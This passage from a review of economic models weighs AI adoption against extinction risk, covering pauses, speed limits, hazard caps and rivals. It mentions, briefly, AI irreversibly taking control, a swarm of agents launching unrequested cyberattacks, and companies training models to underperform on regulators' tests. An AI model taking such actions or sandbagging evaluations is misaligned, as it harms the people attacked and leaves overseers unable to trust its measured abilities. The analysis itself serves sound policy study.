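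At δ = 1 percent, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the recommended period of AI use from 40 years to 4.5 and the risk of extinction from 33 percent to 4 percent. Consumption grows by a factor of 1.57 instead of 55. Jones finds that with γ = 3, society should stop after 2.4 years and accept a 2 percent risk.

The value of γ doesn't affect whether to start, because Jones adjusts each version so that a year of life today is worth 6. The break-even δ is therefore 1.67 percent for every γ. But γ can determine whether a fixed policy helps or harms. Suppose a law allowed exactly twenty years of AI use at a risk of 1 percent a year. Compared with no use, it would raise expected welfare by about 9 percent under log utility and lower it by about 6 percent with γ = 2.

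People at different levels of wealth should also disagree about whether to use a risky AI. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times theirs. The stopping condition then gives a break-even risk of 4 percent a year for the poorer person and 0.77 percent for the richer one, so an AI with a 1 percent annual risk would be worth using only for the poorer person.

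### AI that lengthens lives

Jones's second model lets AI reduce deaths from disease and ageing. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction, and the model calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. AI raises growth to 10 percent or, in an extreme case, makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve mortality, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

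| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The row for γ = 2 can be checked by hand. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent, after allowing for births, and mortality adds another 1 percent, for a total of 2 percent. Without AI, growth is 2 percent and total welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. The first term is the ceiling of 7 in every future year, and the second is the shortfall from that ceiling, which shrinks as people get richer. With AI, growth is 10 percent and the total is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. AI is worth adopting if the chance of survival times 342 exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. If AI also halves mortality,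 the discount rate falls to 1.5 percent, total welfare rises to 458, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29 percent.

Growth can raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to at most 7, while longer lives add years worth at least 6 each. Jones notes that lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units.

A much smaller medical benefit can reverse the recommendation. With γ = 2 and a 10 percent risk of extinction, the planner should reject an AI that brings only growth but, on Jones's formula, accept one that also raises life expectancy from 100 years to about 112. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Both figures are above the cut-off for growth alone and well below the cut-off with halved mortality.

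### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these reversals depend on the annual risk, the growth rate and the effect on mortality, which are unknown, though evidence could in principle narrow them down. Other reversals depend on value judgments that more research on AI would not settle, such as how much future people count.

One factual dispute is over how much AI would raise growth. If AI raised growth to 5 percent instead of 10, the break-even risk would halve to 0.83 percent a year, and an AI with a 1 percent risk would no longer be worth using. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large gains will take time because most tasks depend on "weak links", steps that AI cannot yet do. He expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). He also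 thinks weak links may bring the risks forward, since someone who uses AI to damage one link, such as the financial system, can do great harm. Slower growth and earlier danger would both lower *g*/δ. But if slower progress also lowered the risk in the same proportion as growth, the ratio would stay the same.

The answer also depends on how fast the economy would grow without AI. In Jones's simple model, growth stops when the AI is off, so the model overstates the loss from stopping. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent annual risk, this shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15. In another case, the best period falls to zero. Once ordinary growth is included, the discount rate also affects the answer. With log utility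 and a discount rate of 2 percent, adding ordinary growth lowers the break-even risk from 1.67 percent to about 1.14 percent.

The same post considers a six-month pause that makes AI 5 or 10 percent less risky per year of use. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by 10 percent. Otherwise, the loss from delay outweighs the gain from lower risk. The author later found a coding error in a separate calculation of the best pause length, which had caused the program to settle on local optima. Correcting it revealed worthwhile pauses missing from the original table.

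The choice of discount rate is a value judgment, but whether a lower rate raises or lowers the acceptable risk of extinction depends on how AI affects mortality, which is a factual question. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. If AI leaves mortality unchanged, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the planner now gives great weight to the longer lives of future generations. Two people who both care deeply about the distant future could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much AI will reduce mortality.

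The value placed on a larger population has a similar effect. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) points out that AI could change birth rates as well as death rates. It compares several ways of valuing population, assuming that AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent. The acceptable risk is 30 percent in Jones's original model, 52 percent when the planner values every additional person equally, 36 percent when welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent under a still more cautious rule. The 36 percent figure is doubtful because the calculation sets the starting population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value assigned to extinction, so the present population initially adds no value. Starting from billions of people would make the proportional gain from faster population growth much smaller and lower the acceptable risk.

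Choosing a level of risk aversion, γ, is partly an empirical question and partly a value judgment. Economists can estimate γ from people's choices about money, and harsimony cites a figure of about 1.5. With that figure and δ at 1 percent, the optimal choice in Jones's simple model is to use AI for eight years, with an 8 percent chance of extinction. But a government could accept the estimate and still deny that attitudes to losing income should decide how much extinction risk to take. Jones raises a related doubt about his planner, who treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, although many would consider the first much worse.

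Jones's first paper leaves out spending on safety. In his 2025 paper, he assumes somebody will develop AI anyway and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. In the main case, spending could at most halve a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, and the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. When Jones varies the parameters at random, the best amount averages above 8 percent. The recommendation to spend is harder to reverse than the one about adoption. With the other parameters at their main values, his formula gives zero spending only if the ten-year risk is below about 0.24 percent, a quarter of his estimate. However, he assumes spending can never increase the risk, so his model, like the licensing diagram without an arrow to the race, cannot show that the policy does harm.

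### Learning by waiting

The planner in Jones's model chooses *T* once and learns nothing along the way. In the example where δ is equally likely to be 1 or 2 percent, learning the true value before choosing *T* would raise expected welfare by about 5 percent. Whether this gain is a reason to wait depends on how society learns.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that a social planner learns about the risk of disaster as time passes. Each sector of their economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate, however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the planner's estimate that one is coming, and would do so by the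 same amount if no sector used the technology. They start with a 20 percent chance of disaster and an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming. The estimate falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

When the two technologies suit every sector equally well, the planner should adopt the new one in a sector if:

*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

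*N* and *O* are what the sector would produce with the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the rates at which they improve. The left side is this year's gain from adopting. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss if the sector were stuck with the new technology, where *d* is the damage as a multiple of output and ρ is the discount rate. As μ falls and the new technology improves, more sectors meet the condition for adopting, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

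In the paper's numerical example, damage ranges from one to five times output, and half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. The optimal time to full adoption is about 40 years if the technology improves at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves at 3.8 percent. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities. Fast growth also makes the distant future more important, so the loss from a few years' delay is small in comparison.

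This result depends on the damage being large and on the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman show that in sectors where damage would be smaller than output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption. They use a discount rate of 4 percent, which is only 0.2 points above the faster growth rate, so their formula multiplies a year of damage by 500. At 5 percent, it multiplies the damage by 83, and the order of adoption reverses, with the faster technology fully adopted after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36.

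### Learning by using

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that society discovers harm only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Gans calls the alternative, in which evidence arrives without any use, "lab learning".

The model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* per unit of use and, if it is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner thinks it harmful with probability μ. With no chance to learn, she should use it only if *b* exceeds μ*d*. Now suppose she learns by using, and can stop if she finds harm. Using AI fully in the first period reveals the truth, and she continues only if it is safe. With β as the weight on the second period, her expected welfare is:

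*b* − μ*d* + β(1 − μ)*b*

The last term is the value of what she learns. With this term included, full use is worthwhile whenever μ is below (1 + β)*b*/(*d* + β*b*). The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the expression for welfare gives a plus sign.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, β is 0.9, and a laboratory would detect real harm half the time. Without learning, the planner should use AI if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. The table gives the best level of use in the first period for one estimate below 25 percent and one above it.

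| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learn by using, reversible | Learn by using, irreversible | Learn in the lab, reversible | Learn in the lab, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% | 0% |

At 28 percent, a planner who can reverse her decision should use AI everywhere if she learns by using it and nowhere if she learns in the lab, even though her values and her beliefs about the danger are the same in both cases. At 20 percent, with an irreversible decision, adoption should be either 69 percent or zero, again depending on how she learns. Waiting is best here only if the lab would detect real harm at least 37 percent of the time.

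A planner can learn whether AI is harmful by using it, but when use is irreversible, she cannot undo what she has already adopted. An optimistic planner therefore uses less AI than she would if she could not learn this way, and a mildly pessimistic one uses more. Gans finds that this pattern holds generally.

Neither assumption fits every harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests can work well for products such as medicines, but miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless until millions of people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman had already argued that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads. They accept, though, that society might learn from early use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

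Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity. His argument for early use works only if society can act on what it has learned in a second period, which would be impossible after extinction. The argument could still apply to extreme risks if AI caused smaller accidents first and those accidents were a reliable guide to the larger danger.

### A speed limit

A regulator may not know which kind of learning matters more, and an AI company may know more than she does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. It learns as it scales up and as time passes, and it learns at least as much as the regulator. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers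 less of the harm.

The regulator could use taxes, fixed caps or more complicated rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the level of the technology in each period that changes as the regulator learns. She sets the cap to match how fast she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself, using only her own information. The company may not exceed the cap, but pays nothing if it stays within it.

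They prove that no other policy has a better worst case than the speed limit across everything the company might know and every such preference for risk. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than choose the path herself. If the company knows more, it may go slower than the limit allows. Because the company is more willing to gamble than society, anything that makes it slow down would also justify slowing down for society, so its extra information can only help. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

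The guarantee covers what the company learns, but the regulator still has to know how she herself learns. In the example above, a regulator who thinks AI has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and that its use is irreversible, would set the first cap at 69 percent if she expected to learn by using it, and at zero if she expected to learn in the lab. The best speed limit also depends on how she values growth, harm and delay, on which the other models differ. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.

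They also extend the model to cases where a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research, and where making it safe is harder at larger scales. Slower growth then gives more time for both research and learning, and an adaptive speed limit still has the best worst case. But the model contains only one company, so the proof does not cover a cap that slows one company while a less careful rival continues. Such a cap could raise the total risk, as licensing could in the influence diagram.

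## A pause during rapid AI progress

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can slow a technology at any stage, but the public argument in 2026 was about the period when AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors. Slowing down during that period gives people time to make later systems safer, but it also leaves an imperfectly safe system in use for longer. A pause lowers the total risk only if the first effect is larger.

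### The proposals

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their *compute* (chips, data centres and electricity) to serve customers. A milder rule would set minimum shares, for example 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish. A third option would let companies use AI in their own research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The group's ideal is a cap on existential risk, though it thinks this would be hard to run well. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, which would have to stay below, say, 1 percent a month.

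The group gives an example of what assessors might conclude about the *takeoff*, the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. In this example, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending with AI irreversibly taking control. With the cap on risk, the chance falls to about 40 percent and the United States stays ahead of China. These are all judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both how fast the takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

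In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, also argues for slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the principles for legislation in Amodei's November follow-up, which include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

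### What a month of pause is worth

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model on the AI Futures Project's example in the working paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper's figures show what the project's judgements imply in an illustrative scenario when combined with many further assumptions of Gan's own. They are not estimates of the real danger.

The model has two sources of danger. State hazard, the only kind in Jones's simple model, builds up with time spent at a capability level, because the longer a system is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* comes with each advance in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained model. It depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

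Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both kinds of hazard:

Hazard per month = (*h* + *k* × speed) × exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard per month at the current capability level, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained per month. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a total of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 percent.

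Suppose a lab stops improving its models for a month and then resumes the path it would have followed, at the same speed. Let *m* be the knowledge it gains in that month, *A* the hazard still ahead on the path, and *w* the hazard of standing still for a month. The new knowledge reduces all later hazard by a fraction of about *m*, which saves *mA*. Keeping the current model in use for another month costs *w*. The value of the month is therefore:

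Hazard saved = *mA* − *w*

At the start of the takeoff, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.00235, so a month of pause saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. Later months of the same pause save less, because some of the hazard has already gone. For a pause of δ months, the total saving is:

(*mA* − *w*) × (1 − exp(−*m*δ)) ÷ *m*

The second factor is always positive, so the length of the pause affects the size of the saving but not its sign. A 12-month pause counts as about 7.5 months at the initial rate. It reduces the total hazard by 0.875 to 0.511, which is a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

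That 40 percent is an input to the model. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, so Gan chose *m* to make a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff reproduce the AI Futures Project's figure. By the formula above, any target below 75 percent would have given the first month a positive value. The model therefore cannot show that an early pause helps, because Gan assumed that it does when fitting the model. Gan also chose to apply the 40 percent to a pause at the start, whereas the group was describing a cap on risk, which would slow companies mostly near the end and change how they build their systems. The model is more informative about how the value of a pause varies with its timing and with the productivity of research.

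### When the sign changes

At the start, *mA* equals *w* when *m* is 0.00235 ÷ 1.386, or about 0.0017, which is 2 percent of the fitted value. At the fitted value, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard in the model, but an early pause would still be worthwhile if it removed only 0.2 percent. This calculation holds *A* and *w* fixed. If it instead held fixed how dangerous AI models would be without any safety research, weaker research would also raise *A*, and the break-even value would fall to about half a percent of the fitted value.

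A pause that begins later has a much smaller margin. The table uses Gan's formulas for a lab at full speed, with *A* and *w* again fixed.

| Month when the pause begins | Saved by learning (*mA*) | Cost of waiting (*w*) | Value of the month | Break-even productivity, as a share of the fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 4% |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 17% |
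| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 57% |
| 15.5 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.019 | 77% |
| 16 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 | 111% |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 321% |

A pause at month 12 would do harm only if safety research were about six times less productive than Gan assumes, but at month 15.5 it would do harm if the research were just a quarter less productive. Nobody has measured this productivity, so an error of a quarter would not be surprising. The recommendation to pause is therefore robust for most of the takeoff but fragile near the end.

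The change is abrupt because progress accelerates. Capability takes 15 months to rise halfway and three more to rise the rest of the way, and three quarters of the danger comes from the second half of that rise. By then, it is dangerous to keep running the current model, and less hazard remains that new knowledge could reduce.

The value turns negative at month 15.9 if safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute during the pause. If the lab also moves its capability-research compute into safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and the value turns negative at month 16.7. If all compute serves customers, it learns half as fast, and the value turns negative at month 14.8. More than doubling the rate of learning extends the useful period by less than a month.

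Two further assumptions matter near the end of the takeoff. Gan assigns half of the full-speed danger to state hazard and half to step hazard. If it were all state hazard, *w* would double, and the turning point would move from month 15.9 to about month 14.8. Gan also assumes that the danger stops when the takeoff does, so *A* shrinks to zero at month 18. If survivors of the takeoff faced a further 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and knowledge from the pause reduced this risk too, a pause at month 16 would help. It seems more plausible that some danger would remain, so a late pause is probably better than the table indicates.

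The overall level of danger matters much less. The companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also considers a full-speed risk of 25 percent, which falls to 10 percent under the cap. Both *A* and *w* are then about a fifth of their former values. A month of pause at the start saves 0.024 instead of 0.117, but the turning points do not change.

### Pausing early or late

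The AI Futures Project, by contrast, cares most about slowing down late in the takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. Gan's main scenario leaves out this help, because it assumes that a month of research produces the same knowledge at every capability level. It also assumes that knowledge about early models protects fully against the dangers of later ones.

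Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which compute for capability research moves to safety. In some versions, research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. In others, only half of the knowledge gained at the start is still useful at the end. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

| Research productivity at the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
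|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Rising productivity alone doesn't justify waiting, and fading knowledge alone justifies waiting about two months. Together they move the best start to month 9.2. Even then, a government that paused immediately would lose only 3 points of a 48-point reduction. Pausing immediately instead of at month 9.2 therefore changes only the size of the benefit, whereas pausing after month 16 could make the pause harmful. Month 9.2 is also early in terms of capability, since a full-speed lab would have covered less than a fifth of the range by then, according to Gan's formulas. The scenario gives little support to waiting until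 the late stages the AI Futures Project has in mind.

Amodei's argument about 2023 also implies that safety research becomes more productive as models improve. He compares studying the models of that time to learning about human psychology from bacteria. This plausibly describes the past three years, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how much productivity would rise during the takeoff or how quickly the knowledge would fade.

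According to Gan, the condition that *mA* must exceed *w* also appears in Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Both compare the safety gained with the exposure. Gan adds a choice about how much compute goes to safety research during the pause, and treats the productivity of that research as unknown. Gan also tried letting productivity rise, because a later pause can be worth more in Bostrom's model, which has several phases.

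A cap on monthly hazard can also determine when to pause. Suppose productivity rises, knowledge fades, and the law limits hazard to 0.15 a month. A 12-month pause then keeps the lab within the limit only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too much of the knowledge fades before the most dangerous models arrive, and if it starts later, the lab has already broken the limit. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which reduces risk by 43.2 points, compared with 47.9 for the best start without the cap.

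### Slowing down without learning enough

Unlike a pause, a rule that slows development throughout the takeoff adds time at the dangerous levels as well as the safe ones. Suppose safety research achieves nothing. The total hazard is then the sum, over all capability levels, of *h* for each month the lab spends at a level and *k* for the step itself. Slower progress adds months without changing the hazard from the steps, so it raises total risk, and faster progress lowers it. Gan attributes this accounting to *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, which separates risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress.

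Gan proves that a fixed cut in the share of compute for capability research raises risk whenever safety research is useless or nearly so. In the scenario, minimum compute shares like those the AI Futures Project suggests would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, these minimums raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring labs to use older models for their research raises it by 16.8 points, because this rule slows progress most near the end, when state hazard is highest.

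The two rules break even at very different levels of productivity. Minimum shares raise risk by 4.6 points when productivity is 1 percent of the fitted value, but lower it by 15 points at 25 percent. A straight line between these results crosses zero at roughly 7 percent. The rule about older models raises risk by 6 points at half the fitted productivity and lowers it by 7 points at the full value. A government that knows productivity only to within a factor of two therefore can't tell whether the rule about older models raises or lowers risk, but it doesn't have this problem with minimum shares.

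Slowing down can also do harm when safety research works, because it helps only if it postpones a hazard worse than the present one. In the companion paper, Gan considers a case in which every capability level is equally dangerous, there is no step hazard, and knowledge grows steadily over time. The hazard in any given month is then the same at every speed, and a slower lab faces more months of it before the takeoff ends.

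### A cap on risk

The AI Futures Project's ideal rule is also fragile in this model. Gan caps the combined hazard of three companies at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each company. When the hazard reaches the cap, the lab slows down just enough to stay within it and moves the freed compute to safety research.

At full speed, the hazard passes the cap at month 13.1, and the remaining five months add 1.18 to the total hazard. A capped lab does the same remaining work while adding 0.0492 a month, so the cap lowers total risk only if the lab finishes that work within 1.18 ÷ 0.0492, or 24 months. At the fitted productivity it needs 17 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 64.5 percent. At half that productivity it needs about 30 months, and the chance rises to 81.6 percent because the extra months outweigh the lower monthly hazard.

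Whether this reversal occurs depends on what the modeller holds fixed. The 75 percent risk is for a full-speed takeoff in which labs do some safety research. If that research is half as productive as Gan assumed, the modeller can either keep the 75 percent and conclude that the systems are less dangerous in themselves than she thought, or keep her estimate of their inherent danger and raise the full-speed risk above 75 percent.

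| Productivity, as a share of the fitted value | Full-speed risk kept at 75%: risk with the cap | Danger of the systems kept fixed: full-speed risk | Danger of the systems kept fixed: risk with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.5% | 75.0% | 64.5% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 93.5% | 88.1% |
| 25% | 95.1% | 97.9% | 98.6% |

At half the fitted productivity, the same cap raises risk by 6.6 points under the first revision and lowers it by 5.4 under the second. The AI Futures Project gave no figure for the danger without safety research, so its example does not show which revision is right. The effect also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts 36 months at full speed and the modeller keeps the 75 percent figure, the cap lowers risk by only 0.3 points at half productivity.

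Gan's simulated lab can respond to the cap only by slowing down and doing more safety research. The AI Futures Project expects a cap to encourage other responses, such as safer but more expensive designs, closer monitoring, and withdrawing a model that has misbehaved. Any of these would reduce hazard without adding months to the takeoff. The simulation is therefore a good reason to worry about a cap that companies meet by delay alone, but only a weak reason to reject caps in general. A limit on the total risk over the whole takeoff would avoid this problem, but companies would still need enough time to learn how to meet it.

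### Limiting both risk and delay

A regulator may want to promise both that monthly hazard will stay below the cap and that development will not fall more than a year behind, because a rival might otherwise catch up. Gan calculates how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. To meet the cap, safety knowledge must therefore reach the natural logarithm of 57, about 4.05. A lab that put all its compute into safety research would gain 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity, so it would need 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the 18-month takeoff plus a year of delay. If productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted value (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

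Passing this test isn't enough, since the lab also needs compute to develop its models. Gan therefore constructs a policy called *learn-then-replay*. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the original full-speed path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can match the original pace with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy would work.

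At 69 percent, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers get no AI services from the lab for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can rule out anything below the fitted productivity, a shorter learning period reduces that loss to 4.1 percent with the same 8 percent risk. Unlike Jones, Gan reports services and risk separately instead of combining them into a measure of welfare, so the model doesn't show whether the reduction in risk is worth the lost services.

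This guarantee requires only a lower limit on productivity, which is easier to defend than a probability for every possible value. But the limit has to be high, so a regulator who thinks research might be half as productive as in the scenario cannot give this guarantee. If half of early knowledge loses its value by the end of the takeoff, learn-then-replay needs 107 percent of the fitted productivity instead of 69 percent. Nobody can know whether either condition holds until someone measures how much safety research reduces hazard and how well the results carry over to stronger models.

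### Compute that builds up during a pause

The formula *mA* − *w* assumes that a lab resumes at its old speed. But companies would probably keep buying chips during a pause and progress faster afterwards. This is called a *compute overhang*. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff once an international agreement broke down. Gan notes that Bostrom includes an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

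In Gan's model, however, an overhang makes an early pause look better. Suppose again that safety research achieves nothing, and that a lab pauses for the first 12 months while its compute keeps growing. Waiting adds 0.028 of hazard, but the lab then spends less time at each later, more dangerous level, which removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. The benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, because the AI system that stays in use is by then too dangerous.

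This depends on the assumption that taking a step faster makes it no more dangerous. Gan acknowledges, citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed. If taking a step twice as fast made it twice as dangerous, the faster progress after the pause would add about 0.287 of step hazard. The pause would then raise total hazard by 0.114 and the chance of catastrophe by nearly 3 percentage points. Changing this one functional form would turn the overhang from a benefit into a harm, and there is no evidence about which form is right.

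The change of form matters mainly when safety research is weak. With the fitted productivity and the more pessimistic assumption about speed, a year's pause at the start would still reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 59 percent, compared with 40 percent in the calculation without an overhang.

### A rival catching up

Gan represents foreign competition with the one-year deadline, treating delay as competitively harmless before it and unacceptable after it. The one-year figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which puts the US lead over China at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods, so a US halt would slow them down too.

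In reality, the chance of losing the lead would grow gradually, and *w* does not include the resulting harm. For a rough test, suppose that a pause lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent if the United States stays ahead, but that a rival takes the lead with probability *r* and then runs a risk of 90 percent. The 90 percent figure is invented. The total risk with the pause is 40 + 50*r* percent, so the pause does harm if *r* exceeds 70 percent. If the pause lowers the domestic risk only to 65 percent, it does harm if *r* exceeds 40 percent. If the rival would run the same 75 percent risk as an unpaused United States, no value of *r* makes the pause harmful.

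In a model that counts only catastrophe, a rival can reverse the recommendation only if it is more dangerous than a leader at full speed. Amodei objects to falling behind partly because he thinks it would be bad for authoritarian governments to hold the most powerful AI, even if they never lost control of it. A model that also counted that outcome as a harm would have a lower break-even *r*.

The AI Futures Project also gives a reason a pause might increase the American lead. US companies cannot yet protect their models against theft by foreign governments, so China might obtain any advanced system soon after a US company builds it. If US companies improved their security during the pause, they could keep more of their later progress to themselves. Predicting how rival laboratories would respond to one another's restraint requires a model with more than one player.

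### Evasion

Gan assumes that labs obey the rules. The AI Futures Project does not, and it describes several ways a company could get around them. Before a pause, a company might generate large amounts of training data for later use. During the pause, an outside firm posing as a customer could use the company's models to produce data and then pass the data back to the company. If the government adjusted the rules according to test results, a company could train its models to do badly on the tests. The group would put auditors inside the companies and protect whistleblowers, but it thinks it would be very difficult for a regulator to tell safety research from capability research, partly because most research is probably a mixture of the two.

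In one variation, Gan shows how much this last problem could matter by assuming that a fifth of the compute assigned to safety in effect advances capability, the proportion the AI Futures Project uses in its own projections. Gan readjusts each rule so that it still delays development by a year.

| Rule | Change in risk if safety compute serves only safety | Change in risk if a fifth of it advances capability |
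|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | −58.6 points | −58.6 points |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 points | −48.7 points |
| Cap on monthly hazard | −10.5 points | +23.9 points |

The pause loses about a ninth of its benefit. The cap on hazard goes from helpful to very harmful, because a lab that needs to slow down can no longer move all its freed compute into safety research without speeding up again.

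To prevent evasion, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their safety research. Competitors could then copy any capability progress that a company made with compute meant for safety research. But publication could also make the research worse, because companies might keep their best models and methods out of published experiments. The results would then be less relevant to the systems for which safety research matters most. In Gan's terms, this way of preventing evasion could lower *m*, on which the value of the pause depends.

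## A minimum safety standard that lowers safety

Companies can comply with a safety rule and still weaken its effect. Most AI products involve at least two companies, and if a rule makes one of them do more for safety, the other may lawfully do less. For example, a hospital software firm might adapt a general-purpose language model to write clinical notes. If the law holds only that firm to a safety standard, the company that built the model has less reason to make it safe.

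Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that this response can leave a product less safe than it would be with no rule. They add a regulator to the model in *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), where a general-purpose developer and a specialist invest in the same technology one after the other and share the revenue.

### The developer and the specialist

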